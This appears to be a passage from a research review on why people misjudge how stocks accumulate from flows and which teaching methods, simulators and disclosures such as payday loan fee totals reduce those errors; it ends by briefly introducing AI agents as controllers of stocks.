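| Correct drawings | Admitted to the course | Turned away |
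|---|---|---|
| First four patterns, halfway through | 48% | 31% |
| Last four patterns, at the end | 79% | 23% |
| All eight | 64% | 27% |

This is the best evidence that teaching itself improves people's answers. The admitted students also relied less on the correlation heuristic. Its characteristic mistake appeared in about 21% of all their drawings, compared with about 63% of all drawings by students who were turned away.

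The benefit grew from 18 percentage points halfway through to 56 at the end, although the last four patterns included the hardest ones. More teaching is one likely reason, since the instructor had covered only three of the six parts of the course by the halfway point. Students who kept building models after that would have had much more practice in relating flows to stocks. The halfway test may also have helped the admitted students more than the others, because they could take any questions it raised back to class.

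Motivation could also have widened the gap, though it is unlikely to explain all 56 points. The admitted students were taking tests on a subject they were studying, while the others were answering questions for a course that had rejected them. As at MIT, the final test was part of the course and used the familiar story of people in a store. The study therefore shows that students learned to draw stocks in this kind of problem, but not whether they would recognise a stock elsewhere.

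### Step-by-step guidance or a conflict with one's own answer

A half-term course includes so many activities that its results don't show which ones helped. Phuah compared two specific methods in an experiment with 53 social science undergraduates at the University of Bergen, 46 of whom remained in the analysis.

All the students first sketched the number of people in a supermarket for three patterns of flows. Phuah then randomly assigned them to three groups. The guidance group worked through the same patterns again using the three questions about which flow is larger, which way the stock moves and how its speed changes. After each pattern, students learned whether they were right, and if not, the experimenter drew the correct curve.

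The second method assumed that most people can keep a running total. Students received the flows as numbers, calculated how many people were in the supermarket each minute and plotted the result. The experimenter checked these figures and returned the students' original sketches. A student who had drawn a falling line would now see that her own arithmetic produced a rising one. She then had to explain on the worksheet why the number should rise and why the rise should slow down. Phuah hoped that this conflict would make students doubt their first answer and lead them to discover the rule.

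The third group received no teaching. Everyone finished with three new graphs, which were mirror images of the first three.

| Method | Students | Average score before | Average score after | Students who improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 16 | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| Step-by-step guidance | 14 | 19% | 69% | 71% |
| Running total and reflection | 16 | 21% | 46% | 44% |

Guidance clearly worked better than no teaching. The conflict method did not produce a reliable overall improvement, though students taught with it did better than the untaught group on one of the three graphs. Phuah reports that some students skipped the questions asking them to explain the conflict, and that others gave promising explanations but did not apply them to the next graph.

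These results fit the earlier evidence on feedback, in which many students who learned they were wrong had no better method to try. Phuah's students had calculated the correct answer themselves but still had to work out a general rule from three examples. The guidance group received a procedure they could use immediately.

Ten of the 14 students with guidance improved, compared with 7 of the 16 who faced the conflict. The groups were too small to conclude that guidance is the better method, and a simple test of the difference gives p = .16. A teacher could combine the methods by using the running total to show students that their sketch is wrong and then giving them the three questions.

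The guidance group still had trouble with the third question. On the two graphs where the gap between the flows stayed constant, 86% and 79% drew the stock correctly, but only 43% did on the last graph, where the gap shrank. Students apparently learned to tell whether a stock rises or falls before they learned how the size of the net flow shapes its curve. Phuah tested them immediately on the same kind of problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would remember the procedure later or could use it on other kinds of problems.

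### Whether the learning lasts

In the Austrian study, students did much better four weeks after a single lesson, which is encouraging. But the study had no comparison group, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the lesson.

In *Conquering Stock Flow Failure* (2024), Lungwitz followed people for about two and a half years after a 20-minute lesson. Two groups received hints on how to approach stock problems and described the stock in words before drawing it. One of these groups also received prompts meant to encourage analytical thinking and raise motivation. A control group did the problems without this help. Lungwitz retested 129 people after one to two months and 73 at the end, using drawing problems and questions about when a stock was largest or smallest.

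After one to two months, the group with the extra prompts did better than the control group on the questions (p = .03), but not reliably better on the drawings. The other teaching group showed no advantage on either. After two and a half years, neither teaching group did reliably better than the control group on any measure.

With two groups, two kinds of problem and two follow-ups, there were eight chances to find an effect. If the lesson had no lasting benefit and the eight comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one result this strong would be roughly a fifth. The single positive result is therefore weak evidence that any benefit lasted even two months.

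The final test is also weak evidence that the benefit disappeared, because with only 73 people in three groups it could have missed a substantial effect. On the drawing problems, the group with the extra prompts scored an estimated 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations higher than the control group, assuming equal group sizes. The uncertainty around that estimate runs from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about one standard deviation, which would be large for 20 minutes of teaching.

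The people who came back also seem to have been unusually good at these problems. Lungwitz found that the smaller groups who returned had higher average scores from the first session, which makes it harder to know how a typical participant would have done. The control group also apparently received explanations of the answers at the end of the first session. If so, the follow-ups compared more teaching with less, and could underestimate the benefit of teaching over no teaching.

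Better mathematics grades predicted higher scores on both kinds of problem one to two months later, even after Lungwitz accounted for interest in mathematics and other characteristics. A short lesson therefore made less difference to later scores than the skills people already had. The longer courses at MIT and in India gave students far more practice, so their effects may last longer, but neither study tested students after the course ended.

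### Whether it carries over

Nearly all the tests in these studies were similar to what students had practised. Sterman and the Indian researchers asked about people in a store, and Phuah asked about people in a supermarket. The Austrian problems about hospitals and car parks differed a little more, but still involved counting people or things as they came and went.

The climate problem that Pala and Vennix used comes closest to a test of far transfer, because students had to apply what they learned in a general course to the atmosphere. Their scores did not reliably improve. Because the problem also involved delays, students may have failed to recognise carbon dioxide as a stock, or they may have recognised it and made a different mistake. A problem about a hospital's waiting list or a government's debt that required only the net-flow rule would avoid this ambiguity.

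There is also little evidence on whether such teaching improves decisions. Sterman describes a study by Jensen in which people tried to keep simulated populations of rabbits and foxes in balance. Fifteen system dynamics students succeeded about as often as 22 engineering students and 10 first-year students, but the groups were small and differed in many ways besides their training. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies of people who learned by building or using such models. Only eight measured how well people performed when making decisions, and the review found little evidence on whether working with models improves decisions outside the laboratory.

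## Practice in simulated systems

In a microworld, people set the flows themselves and see what happens to the stock, while teaching on paper usually shows them flows that somebody else has chosen. They can do this dozens of times in half an hour, whereas a government that cuts its emissions or a herder who sells some animals may wait years to see the effect of one decision.

### How the practice works

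Several of the experiments use the Dynamic Climate Change Simulator, which shows the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere as liquid in a tank, with one pipe for emissions, another for absorption and a line marking the target level. In the version used in *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, the person enters a rate for each pipe, and the simulation moves forward five years and updates the level. The person then sees how far the level is from the target and chooses new rates, making twenty decisions over a simulated century.

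Suppose the tank holds 900 gigatons of carbon and the target is 936. A player who leaves absorption at 4 gigatons a year and changes only the emissions might produce this sequence:

| Years | Emissions per year | Absorption per year | Change over five years | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 8 | 4 | +20 | 920 |
| 6–10 | 8 | 4 | +20 | 940 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | +10 | 950 |
| 16–20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 950 |
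| 21–25 | 2 | 4 | −10 | 940 |

In the third row, the player has passed the target and cuts emissions by a quarter, but the level keeps rising. Players could learn something here that they could not learn from a printed graph, because those who rely on the correlation heuristic expect a fall and see within seconds that they were wrong. Elimination is also less useful here than on the store task, because the right emissions depend on the current level.

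But the player in the table may learn much less than this. The player can bring the level back to 940 by year 25 by acting like a thermostat, cutting emissions when the level is above the target and raising them when it is below. This doesn't require noticing that the level held steady in the one period when emissions equalled absorption. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* explains learning in the simulator by supposing that people remember individual decisions and reuse those that brought the level closer to the target. A player could do well by relying on such memories without learning a general rule.

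The thermostat rule works badly when a decision has slow effects or the player can rarely change it. In *Human “Mis”- perceptions of Climate Change*, Dutt and Gonzalez gave 53 students an earlier version of the simulator in 2009. The students set only the emissions, while absorption was a fixed percentage of the carbon dioxide above a baseline. They knew about the delays and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for keeping the carbon dioxide within 15 gigatons of the target.

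Students who could change emissions every four years were further from the target than those who could change them every two years, with median gaps of 62 and 46 gigatons. The median gap was also 62 gigatons when absorption was slow, compared with 37 when it was faster, though the groups with slow absorption also had to manage 200 simulated years instead of 100. On average, students in all four groups stayed outside the permitted range. Dutt and Gonzalez add that students facing the longest delays reached the target soonest and then had the most trouble staying there, although the differences in timing were not statistically reliable. This pattern would be expected if students kept emissions high until they saw the level reach the target.

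### From the simulator to a drawing

In a 2012 experiment, Dutt and Gonzalez tested whether people who had practiced in a simulator could later use what they learned without it. According to *Interactive Climate Change Simulator an Effective Learning Tool*, a summary from the North American Association for Environmental Education, the researchers randomly assigned 120 people aged 18 to 55 to two groups. One group did the climate task on paper, drawing the emissions and absorption that would produce a given curve of carbon dioxide. The other worked on the same problem in the simulator before doing the paper task.

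People who had used the simulator made fewer errors on paper. Half of each group had studied science or technology, and those people relied on the correlation heuristic less than the others only if they had used the simulator. However, the simulator and the paper task used the same curve and the same target of 938 gigatons, so participants could have drawn roughly what they remembered entering.

*Experience in a Climate Microworld* improves on this design by testing participants on a different problem from the one they practiced. Its first experiment divided 100 students at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi into four groups of 25. Two groups played two rounds in the simulator, and the other two played the video game Tetris for the same amount of time.

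Students in one practice group controlled blood glucose in one round and room temperature in the other, following the same curve both times. They then drew the flows for two problems with that curve, one about room temperature and one about carbon dioxide, a context they had not practiced.

The other practice group learned with different curves. In both rounds, carbon dioxide rose from 765 to 936 gigatons, levelling off in 2100 in one round and in 2070 in the other. The students then drew the flows for the 2100 curve and for a new one in which carbon dioxide fell before levelling off.

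The researchers checked each drawing for two kinds of error. A drawing showed the correlation heuristic if its emissions and concentration had a correlation of at least 0.8. It showed a mass balance error if its flows could not have moved the stock in the right direction, or if emissions and absorption differed by more than half a gigaton a year when the stock was supposed to be level. Each Tetris group did the same two test problems as one of the practice groups.

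| Problem in the test | New to the practice group? | Heuristic, after Tetris | Heuristic, after practice | Mass balance error, after Tetris | Mass balance error, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising carbon dioxide | No | 56% | 28% | 84% | 48% |
| Falling carbon dioxide | New curve | 76% | 32% | 76% | 40% |
| Room temperature | No | 96% | 24% | 92% | 20% |
| Carbon dioxide after other stories | New story | 92% | 44% | 88% | 24% |

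Practice reduced both errors on all four problems, including the two new ones. The gains are large for two rounds in a simulator, and the control groups make it unlikely that a general warm-up at a computer explains them.

The mass balance score better shows whether students got the problem right, because a correct drawing can count as use of the heuristic. Students drew both emissions and absorption. If emissions rise steadily from 8 to 10 gigatons while absorption rises from 4 to 10, the concentration climbs and then levels off, as the problem requires. But because emissions and concentration both rise, their correlation is well above 0.8, so this correct drawing is scored as use of the heuristic.

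The heuristic score also deserves less trust because two control groups differed widely on it. Both had only played Tetris and were given the same carbon dioxide problem (the first and last rows of the table), yet 56% of one group and 92% of the other seemed to use the heuristic. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000. Each group also had a different second problem, which half of each group may have solved first, and this could have affected their drawings. Students who had practised with glucose and temperature did 48 percentage points better on this measure than their own control group, but only 12 points better than the other one. The mass balance scores don't have this problem, since the two Tetris groups scored 84% and 88%.

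The problem with a falling carbon dioxide curve gives the most convincing evidence that some students learned how flows change a stock. During practice, carbon dioxide had only risen, so emissions had to exceed absorption until the two were equal. A student who copied that pattern would get the falling curve wrong, because it requires emissions to stay below absorption until the end. On this problem, 60% of students who had practiced avoided a mass balance error, compared with 24% of those who had played Tetris. With 25 students in each group, the true gain could plausibly be from 10 to 62 percentage points.

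The new story is a limited test because students could succeed by remembering the shape of the two flows. The story changed from glucose and room temperature to carbon dioxide, but the curve was the one they had already followed twice. No group was tested on a new story and a new curve together. Every student also took the test immediately after practice. The researchers ask whether students learned about the climate or only how to use the tool.

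Kumar and Dutt (2018), in *Alleviating misconceptions about Earth's climate*, report another experiment, with 120 people, in which practice again reduced errors whether or not the stock behaved the same way in the test as in practice. The same researchers used the same simulator, so a replication by another group would add more. All the students in *Experience in a Climate Microworld* had a background in science, engineering or mathematics. In the 2012 experiment, people with such backgrounds relied on the heuristic less after practice than others did, so the general public would probably gain less from practice.

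### When one round is not enough

The second experiment in *Experience in a Climate Microworld* found almost no benefit from practice. Ninety students played either Tetris or a single round in the simulator, where some had an easy curve and others a more winding one. All then drew the flows for the falling curve. The mass balance error appeared in 90% of drawings after Tetris and in 83% after practice with either curve. The heuristic appeared in 60% after Tetris, 63% after the easy curve and 50% after the more winding one, and none of these differences was reliable.

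The researchers had thought harder practice might prepare students better. They suggest that it failed because keeping track of emissions, absorption and a complicated curve took too much mental effort. This can't be the whole explanation, since students who practised with the easy curve did no better.

The researchers also point out that students in this experiment played one round, whereas those in the first experiment played two. A second round lets people apply what they noticed in the first. The two rounds in the first experiment also differed from each other, which may have helped students see what stayed the same. No group repeated an identical round, so the study can't separate the benefit of variety from that of more practice.

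Chance may also have widened the contrast between the experiments. On the falling curve, practice reduced mass balance errors by 36 points in the first experiment and by 7 in the second, and a simple test of the difference between those gains gives a p value of about .05. The second experiment's data make a gain of more than about 25 points from one round unlikely, but they easily fit a gain of 10 or 15.

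### Using the simulator while solving the problem

In the third experiment, 30 students could use the simulator while they drew the flows for the falling curve, so they didn't have to remember anything from practice. They entered emissions and absorption for each of ten decades, and the simulator calculated the resulting concentration in a second or two. They could reset it and try other numbers. Another 30 students played Tetris first and drew the flows without help.

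Of the students who had the simulator, 43% made a mass balance error, compared with 90% of those without it. The heuristic appeared in 30% of drawings made with the simulator and 60% of those made without it. Both improvements were statistically reliable. The students who played Tetris had exactly the same scores as those in the second experiment, which used the same test problem, so the two experiments can be roughly compared. About 57% of students avoided the mass balance error when they could try out their answers, but only 17% did after a single round of practice.

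The students were not given another problem to solve without the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had learned anything. A student could have typed in two sets of numbers, seen which produced a curve closer to the required one, and copied those numbers onto the page.

More surprisingly, 43% still made the error even though the simulator could have shown them that their flows were wrong. Students used it three times on average and at most seven times, and those who used it more made no fewer errors. Some may have stopped when the curve looked close enough. A gap of 1 gigaton a year between emissions and absorption in the last decade changes the concentration by only 10 gigatons, which is hard to see on a graph that covers hundreds, but the researchers would have counted the gap as an error. Others may not have known which flow to change, since the simulator calculated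 the effect of any plan but students had to come up with the plan themselves.

### Good results without understanding, and the reverse

Researchers can measure how well people perform in a simulation or what they know about it. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga (2012), in *Assessing Understanding and Learning About Dynamic Systems*, reviewed research on single-player simulators and concluded that neither can be inferred from the other. *How can we assess whether our simulation models improve the system understanding* (2009) points out that people whose results improve over repeated trials may have found the right rules or may have improved by trial and error.

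A task about reindeer shows how the two can diverge. Erling Moxnes designed it, and Sawicka and Kopainsky (2008) describe it in detail in *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems*. The player manages a herd that has overgrazed a lichen pasture, and must restore the largest herd the pasture can support, as quickly as possible. Lichen is the stock, its growth is the inflow and grazing is the outflow. Growth is slow when the lichen is thin, reaches a maximum of 100 grams per square metre a year when there are 600 grams per square metre, and slows again when the lichen is thicker.

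The pasture starts with 488 grams of lichen. The best plan is to remove every reindeer for a year, which lets the lichen grow to 584.5 grams. In the second year, the lichen grows by 100 grams and needs only 15.5 to reach 600, so the herd can eat the other 84.5, enough for about 1,056 animals. From the third year, the herd can eat all 100 grams of new growth, which supports 1,250 animals indefinitely. In their first attempt, many people instead enlarge the herd, even though the instructions contain all the information they need.

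A player could do well here with little understanding. Someone who has seen the lichen collapse may keep fewer animals next time, and after several attempts may settle near 1,250 without knowing why thick lichen grows slowly. A player who understands the growth curve could still do badly by misreading the goal. One of Sawicka and Kopainsky's students thought the aim was to have as many reindeer as possible in year 15. The student kept almost none towards the end so that the pasture could feed 5,000 in the final year, a strategy that takes a fair grasp of how lichen builds up.

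Sawicka and Kopainsky tested whether people would manage the pasture better if they could explore it first. They gave eight students at ETH Zurich a small simulation of lichen and grazing. The simulation started first with the ideal amount of lichen, then with too much, and finally with too little. Four students managed the herd well on their first real attempt, and the researchers classed all eight as successful by the third. The group's first attempt was about as good as the second or third attempts of Moxnes's earlier participants, who had received only written instructions.

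There were only eight students, and they had no control group of their own, so the results could establish very little. Most were taking agricultural economics and said their courses had helped. However, Moxnes had found that even people with long professional experience tended to fail at first.

The later experiments in *Simulator‐supported descriptions of complex dynamic problems* (Kopainsky and Sawicka, 2011) tested whether adding an interactive simulation to written instructions helps people with a well-known task in managing a natural resource. The simulation improved both their results and their understanding, and data on mental effort suggested that it helped them form a more accurate picture of the task. These improvements are group averages, however, so the people who managed the resource better may not be the same people who learned to explain it.

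Even an incomplete understanding of a system seems to help people make decisions. O'Neill and colleagues describe work by Gary and Wood (2016), who found that people with more accurate mental models (their own pictures of what affects what) made better decisions. People didn't need an accurate picture of the whole system, as long as they understood its most important parts. Someone managing the pasture may only need to know that thin lichen needs rest. A high score therefore can't show how much of the system a player understands, and a player with large gaps in understanding may do well until the part they don't understand begins to matter.

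Several tests can separate the two. Researchers can ask players of the climate simulator to predict whether the level will rise or fall before they press the button, and to explain why. They can also set a new problem on which the old habit fails, such as the falling curve, or remove the help and see whether the improvement remains.

### How researchers measure learning from models

The review by O'Neill and colleagues covers 32 studies, selected from an initial 54 and published from 2010 to 2024, in which people learned from a system dynamics model. Of these, 23 were experiments and 9 were case studies. In 19 studies people used an existing model, as in a simulator, and in 16 they helped to build one. Only three studies included both, so there is little direct evidence on which teaches more.

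The studies measured learning in four ways, and some used more than one:

- Thirteen tested dynamic reasoning, for example by asking how a stock would behave.
- Thirteen compared a diagram of what people thought affected what with an expert's diagram.
- Eight measured decisions, such as how close people came to a target in a simulator.
- Five measured whether members of a group came to share the same view.

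All eight studies of decisions used an existing model in a laboratory experiment, so the review has no field evidence on whether models improve real decisions. Most studies also tested people within minutes or hours, which leaves open whether the learning lasts or carries over to new problems.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because only one person coded the studies. That person coded each study twice, first in an early round and then from the full text, and went back to the source where the two disagreed. This catches slips, but nobody else checked the judgements, and deciding whether a study treats learning as better understanding or better decisions often takes judgement. Some of the 13 studies of dynamic reasoning, including the experiments on analytical questions and on thinking aloud described earlier, didn't have people use a model.

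The search also missed relevant work. The review cites none of the climate simulator experiments described above, although one appeared in *System Dynamics Review*, a journal the reviewers searched. Adding them would not fill the gap in field evidence, because they also took place in the laboratory and measured answers to a drawing problem.

### Guidance around the simulation

Practice alone can leave people with the wrong idea of how a system works, so designers often add help, which educators call scaffolding. Some show players the model's structure, for example in a diagram of its stocks and flows, so that they can see why a stock rose or fell. Others start with a simple version and add complications gradually. A teacher may also hold a debriefing to go over what happened and connect it to the model's structure.

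Showing people the model has produced mixed results. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga describe an experiment by Größler, Maier and Milling (2000) with three groups. One could see the model's structure on the screen, another heard a lecture about it, and the third had both. Understanding improved significantly in the two groups that heard the lecture, but not in the group that only saw the structure, which also performed worse than the others. People who don't know how to read a diagram may find it one more thing to keep track of.

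Diagrams did better in other studies in the same review. Langley and Morecroft (2004) gave people a map of causes and effects during practice and then took it away. Their results improved fastest and stayed high without the map, which suggests that they had learned something from it. Maxwell (1995) found that pointing out what to watch when making a decision improved understanding more than explaining the structure did. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga conclude that explaining the structure works if people can also practise using the explanation.

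The evidence for starting simply is more consistent. In the Kopainsky and Sawicka experiments, people explored simpler parts of the problem before they took on the whole, and both their results and their understanding improved. In the reindeer task, for example, a small simulation lets people learn how lichen responds to grazing before they manage a herd. Yasarcan (2009) also found gains in results and understanding, and checked statistically that practice alone did not explain the better results. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga found that such changes to the order and timing of learners' activities helped understanding at least as much as adding features to the screen. But in every study they reviewed that found an improvement, learners remained well short of expert understanding.

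Help before the first decision is especially important when mistakes are hard to undo. Sewell and colleagues asked people to run a simulated economy and at least double its size. Each year, players saw the size of the economy, the concentration of carbon dioxide and the temperature, and set a growth target. Higher growth added more carbon dioxide, which warmed the planet after a delay, and the warming then reduced growth. Past a certain temperature, no target would make the economy grow. A player who set high targets got good results for many years, and the results worsened only when it was too late to change strategy.

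Sewell and colleagues told some players how economic activity, emissions and warming affected one another. Those players came close to the best possible strategy and avoided dangerous warming, and the benefit lasted through more than 200 decisions. Early feedback could not have given them this information, because the harm had not yet appeared. The explanation may also have worked partly as a warning, since a player told that growth causes warming and that warming hurts growth has good reason to be cautious, even without understanding how carbon dioxide accumulates.

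A debriefing can't prevent mistakes in the simulation, but it can change what people learn from them. A teacher could go back to the five-year period in which emissions fell from 8 to 6 and the level still rose, and ask the player to explain it and then compare it with the period in which both flows were 4. This would direct attention to the relation between the flows, which a player trying to reach the target can easily miss. O'Neill and colleagues list guided debriefing among the features that strongly affect what people learn from simulators. The simulator studies that Kopainsky and Saldarriaga compare varied the screen, the instructions and the practice, so they don't show how much a debriefing adds. Researchers could easily test this in the climate experiments by giving one group a short discussion between the last round and the drawing, and another group an extra round of the same length.

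## Aids that calculate the stock

Most of the methods described so far try to get people to work out a stock themselves. A decision aid can calculate it for them and show them the result.

A running total, such as a bank balance, shows how much has built up so far, while a projection shows how much will build up if the assumptions about the flows hold. A statement of total cost projects what someone will pay, such as the fees on a loan over three months.

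### What the calculation needs

Running totals and projections both add each period's net flow to the starting level. A running total requires a record of both flows. A projection also requires a choice of how far ahead it extends and an assumption about the flows over that time.

If the starting level is 10 too high, the calculated total stays 10 too high, but a repeated error in a flow accumulates. For example, if 1,000 people enter and leave a store every day and the exit sensor misses 2% of those who leave, the display will show 600 people in an empty store after 30 days. To correct this, people can count the stock directly now and then and reset the total, as shops do when they check their shelves against their records.

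Leaving out part of the calculation can do more damage than measuring it badly. An aid that omits the starting level can still show when the store is fullest, but not whether it holds more people than the fire rules allow. If the aid omits the outflow, its total keeps rising all day, even while the store empties. A projection with too short a horizon can make a harmful plan look good. In the simulated economy that Sewell and colleagues used, high growth targets brought good results for many years before warming undid them, so a ten-year projection could have favoured the wrong strategy.

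Future flows are the hardest part of the calculation, because nobody can measure them. The designer has to make an assumption about them, which the user then has to notice.

### Screens that show the state of a system

People who control a stock need to know its size and decide what to do about it. In Sterman's *Misperceptions of feedback in dynamic decision making* (1989), participants managed a simulated economy and had to invest in enough productive capacity to meet demand. The overwhelming majority caused large and costly swings, even though they had complete information about how the economy worked and the current and past values of every variable.

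Bois, in *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, explains how the swings arise. Capacity is a stock that starts at 500 units and loses 10% every two years. In each two-year round, consumer industries order 450 units, and the player orders the 50 needed to replace what wears out. In year 4, the consumer industries' orders rise permanently to 500. Capacity must now reach about 556, because a tenth of it is used to replace what wears out. But new capacity takes time to arrive, so unfilled orders pile up and players order far too much. When all the new capacity arrives, the backlog vanishes and players stop ordering until capacity has worn down, and then the cycle repeats.

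Similar swings occur in the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order goods from one another. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* describes how a retailer who sees a small rise in demand orders a little extra, the wholesaler takes this for a lasting increase and orders even more, and so on up the chain. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the swings persisted even when every player knew the distribution of customer demand, so a better demand forecast alone is unlikely to prevent them.

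Other researchers suspected that Sterman's players had trouble finding and interpreting the information. According to Bois, Richardson and Rohrbaugh (1990) added the current depreciation and shortfall to the game board, and half the players did better while half did worse. Howie and colleagues (2000) put all the information on one screen. Their results were also mixed, but they concluded that the better presentation did improve scores. They also tested players' knowledge of the economy before and after the game and found it far from complete both times, so a better screen can apparently help people who still don't understand the underlying system.

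Bois gave all his players the screen from Howie's study and tested whether a calculation would help further. He randomly assigned 150 students to groups, about half of whom received a card with this rule:

Order = 2 × depreciation + ½ × shortfall − capital already on order

The shortfall is the total backlog minus current capacity, or zero if capacity is larger. Suppose depreciation is 50, the backlog has risen to 550, capacity is 500, and 50 units of capital are already on order. The rule gives 100 + 25 − 50 = 75. Subtracting the capital on order stops players from making the usual mistake of ordering the same capacity twice. Separately, half the students received a new tutorial about the game.

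The card and the tutorial each improved average scores over two games (p < .05), but by far less than following the card's rule would have. Lower scores are better. A player who followed the rule exactly would have scored 67, and the best possible score was 19. The typical score across all players, including those with the card, was about 550. Bois saw some players discard the card and others start the calculations and give up. A computer could have done the arithmetic for them and displayed the suggested order, though players could still have ignored it.

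Even the modest benefit is somewhat uncertain. Bois excluded 12 students who scored above 4,000, which could distort the comparison if the card affected how many people failed that badly. He also found a reliable benefit only among students who strongly agreed afterwards that they had done their best. He attributes this to motivation, but students who had just done well may also have been more willing to say they had tried hard.

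Showing people how a system has changed over time may help them more than training them in advance. In Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid's *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (1993), people managed simulated software projects. Some saw only numerical reports of the results, some could look at graphs of the main variables over time and a table summarising them, and some had an hour of training first. Those with the graphs and table did best, followed by those who had the training.

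The best display for making decisions may not be the best for learning. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, 2002), people controlled an inventory with feedback in either graphs or tables. The graph group performed better, but the table group showed stronger evidence of learning. Neither group responded faster. Both groups could name the complications they faced but could not deal with them effectively.

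A likely reason is that a graph lets people see a trend that they would have to work out from a table, which helps as long as they have the graph. A warehouse manager who always has the screen should probably get the graph, while a trainee who will later work without it may gain more from the table. These results don't conflict with the finding that tables and graphs of flows led to similar scores on the store task, because people in that experiment got no feedback from their own decisions.

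### Adding up the fees on a payday loan

Researchers can test calculated totals outside the laboratory with payday borrowers. A payday lender in the United States typically charges $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed, and the loan is due on the borrower's next payday. Someone who can't repay can refinance the loan and pay the fee again. At $15 per $100, a $300 loan costs $45 every two weeks. After three months of refinancing, the borrower has paid $270 in fees and still owes the original $300.

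The stock here is the total paid in fees. It has no outflow, so multiplication is enough to calculate it, but many borrowers have apparently not done so. Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, surveyed 185 borrowers by phone in October 2008 and asked what it costs to borrow $300 for three months. About 40% said they did not know. Of those who gave a figure, about 30% were roughly right, and most gave the fee for a single pay cycle. That answer resembles the one from students who wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 when asked how many people were in a store, though some borrowers may have misheard the question or given it little thought.

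These borrowers had already taken part in an experiment in which researchers tested three messages at 77 stores of a national chain of lenders between May and September 2008. Staff handed over the cash in envelopes, and a random schedule determined which message, if any, the envelopes carried each day. About a fifth of the borrowers whom staff asked to take part agreed, 1,441 in all.

- The first message gave the total fees on a $300 loan for periods from two weeks ($45) to three months ($270), next to the cost of borrowing the same amount on a credit card ($2.50 to $15).
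- The second compared the loan's annual interest rate of 443% with the rates on a credit card, a car loan and a subprime mortgage.
- The third showed how long borrowers typically take to pay off a loan.

Over roughly the next four months, borrowers who got the ordinary envelope took out a loan in 54% of pay cycles and borrowed an average of $235 per cycle, counting cycles without a loan as zero. The table shows how much lower both figures were with each message.

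| Message | Pay cycles with a loan | Average amount borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Total fees | 5.9 points lower | $55 lower (23%) |
| Annual interest rate | 3.5 points lower | $38 lower (16%) |
| Time to repay | 3.7 points lower | $28 lower (12%) |

The total-fees message cut the frequency of borrowing by about 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 percentage points. It was the only message with a consistently reliable effect on frequency. But the differences between the messages could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that the total helped is stronger than the evidence that it helped more than the other information. The effect also seemed to grow, from 3.5 percentage points in the first pay cycle to 6.4 in the second. If the message had only startled people at the counter, its effect should have faded. Bertrand and Morse suggest that borrowers needed a cycle to save enough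 to pay off the loan.

The records cover only one chain, so the fall in borrowing might not be real if people went to other lenders. The effect was just as large in the five stores with no competitor in the same zip code, but only 66 borrowers used those stores. Lenders might also respond to a law requiring such envelopes, for instance by having staff play down the message. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a Credit Slips blog post on consumer credit, points out that the trial held the lender's behaviour fixed, which seriously limits how far its results apply elsewhere.

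The fall in borrowing does not show that anyone came to understand accumulation. J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a summary by a poverty research centre, takes the results as a sign that financial literacy may substantially affect whether people borrow. But the envelope already showed the total, so a borrower could see that $270 was a lot of money without being able to work out the cost of a different loan. The comparison with a credit card may also have put people off, whether or not they paid attention to how the fees grew. Bertrand and Morse acknowledge that the message combined several ideas and that they can't isolate the one that worked.

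### Repayment projections on credit card bills

Since February 2010, US law has required nearly every consumer credit card bill to show how many months it would take to clear the balance with minimum payments, and what this would cost in total. The bill must also show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months, and the total cost of paying that way. Both projections assume that the cardholder borrows nothing more on the card.

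That assumption can make a correct calculation misleading. Suppose someone owes $3,000 at 1.5% interest a month. Paying about $108 a month clears the debt in three years. But if the person also charges $100 of new purchases every month, the balance after three years is about $4,700, because $100 of each payment only offsets the new purchases and the remaining $8 doesn't cover the interest.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, measured the effect in data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. They compared changes in payments on consumer cards with changes on small business cards, which the law did not cover. The share of consumer accounts paying about the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. Among accounts owing more than $1,000, it rose by about 0.8 points, from a base of 7.2%.

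Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether some of these cardholders had lowered their payments to the suggested amount, because the shift was tiny compared with normal monthly variation. They found no evidence of a change in payments overall. To get an upper limit on the savings, they assumed that everyone who moved to the 36-month amount had previously paid nothing. Each person would then save $24 a year in interest, for a national total of about $57 million a year. The same law's limits on card fees saved borrowers an estimated $11.9 billion a year, about 200 times as much.

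The payday message had a much larger effect on behaviour than the card projections. It reduced the number of pay cycles with a loan by 11%, whereas the projections moved about one account in 250 to the suggested payment. This raised the number of accounts paying the suggested amount by 8%, so the two effects are closer in relative terms, but paying a suggested amount is a much narrower outcome than not borrowing.

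The two studies also reached people in different ways. Borrowers received the payday message with their cash, and everyone in the trial had volunteered. The card study counted all account holders, including those who banked online and rarely opened a statement, and about 30% of cardholders already paid in full each month. Because of these differences, the gap in results doesn't show that totals work better than projections, though it does suggest that a calculation on a monthly bill will do little for most people. The cardholders who did change their payments may have taken the 36-month payment as a recommendation, without thinking about how the debt would run down.

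### AI agents that control stocks

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task over many steps. It can explain a stock problem in ordinary language and take into account details that no formula covers. But a language model may not keep a correct running total, so researchers have begun to test agents on the kinds of tasks that people find hard.

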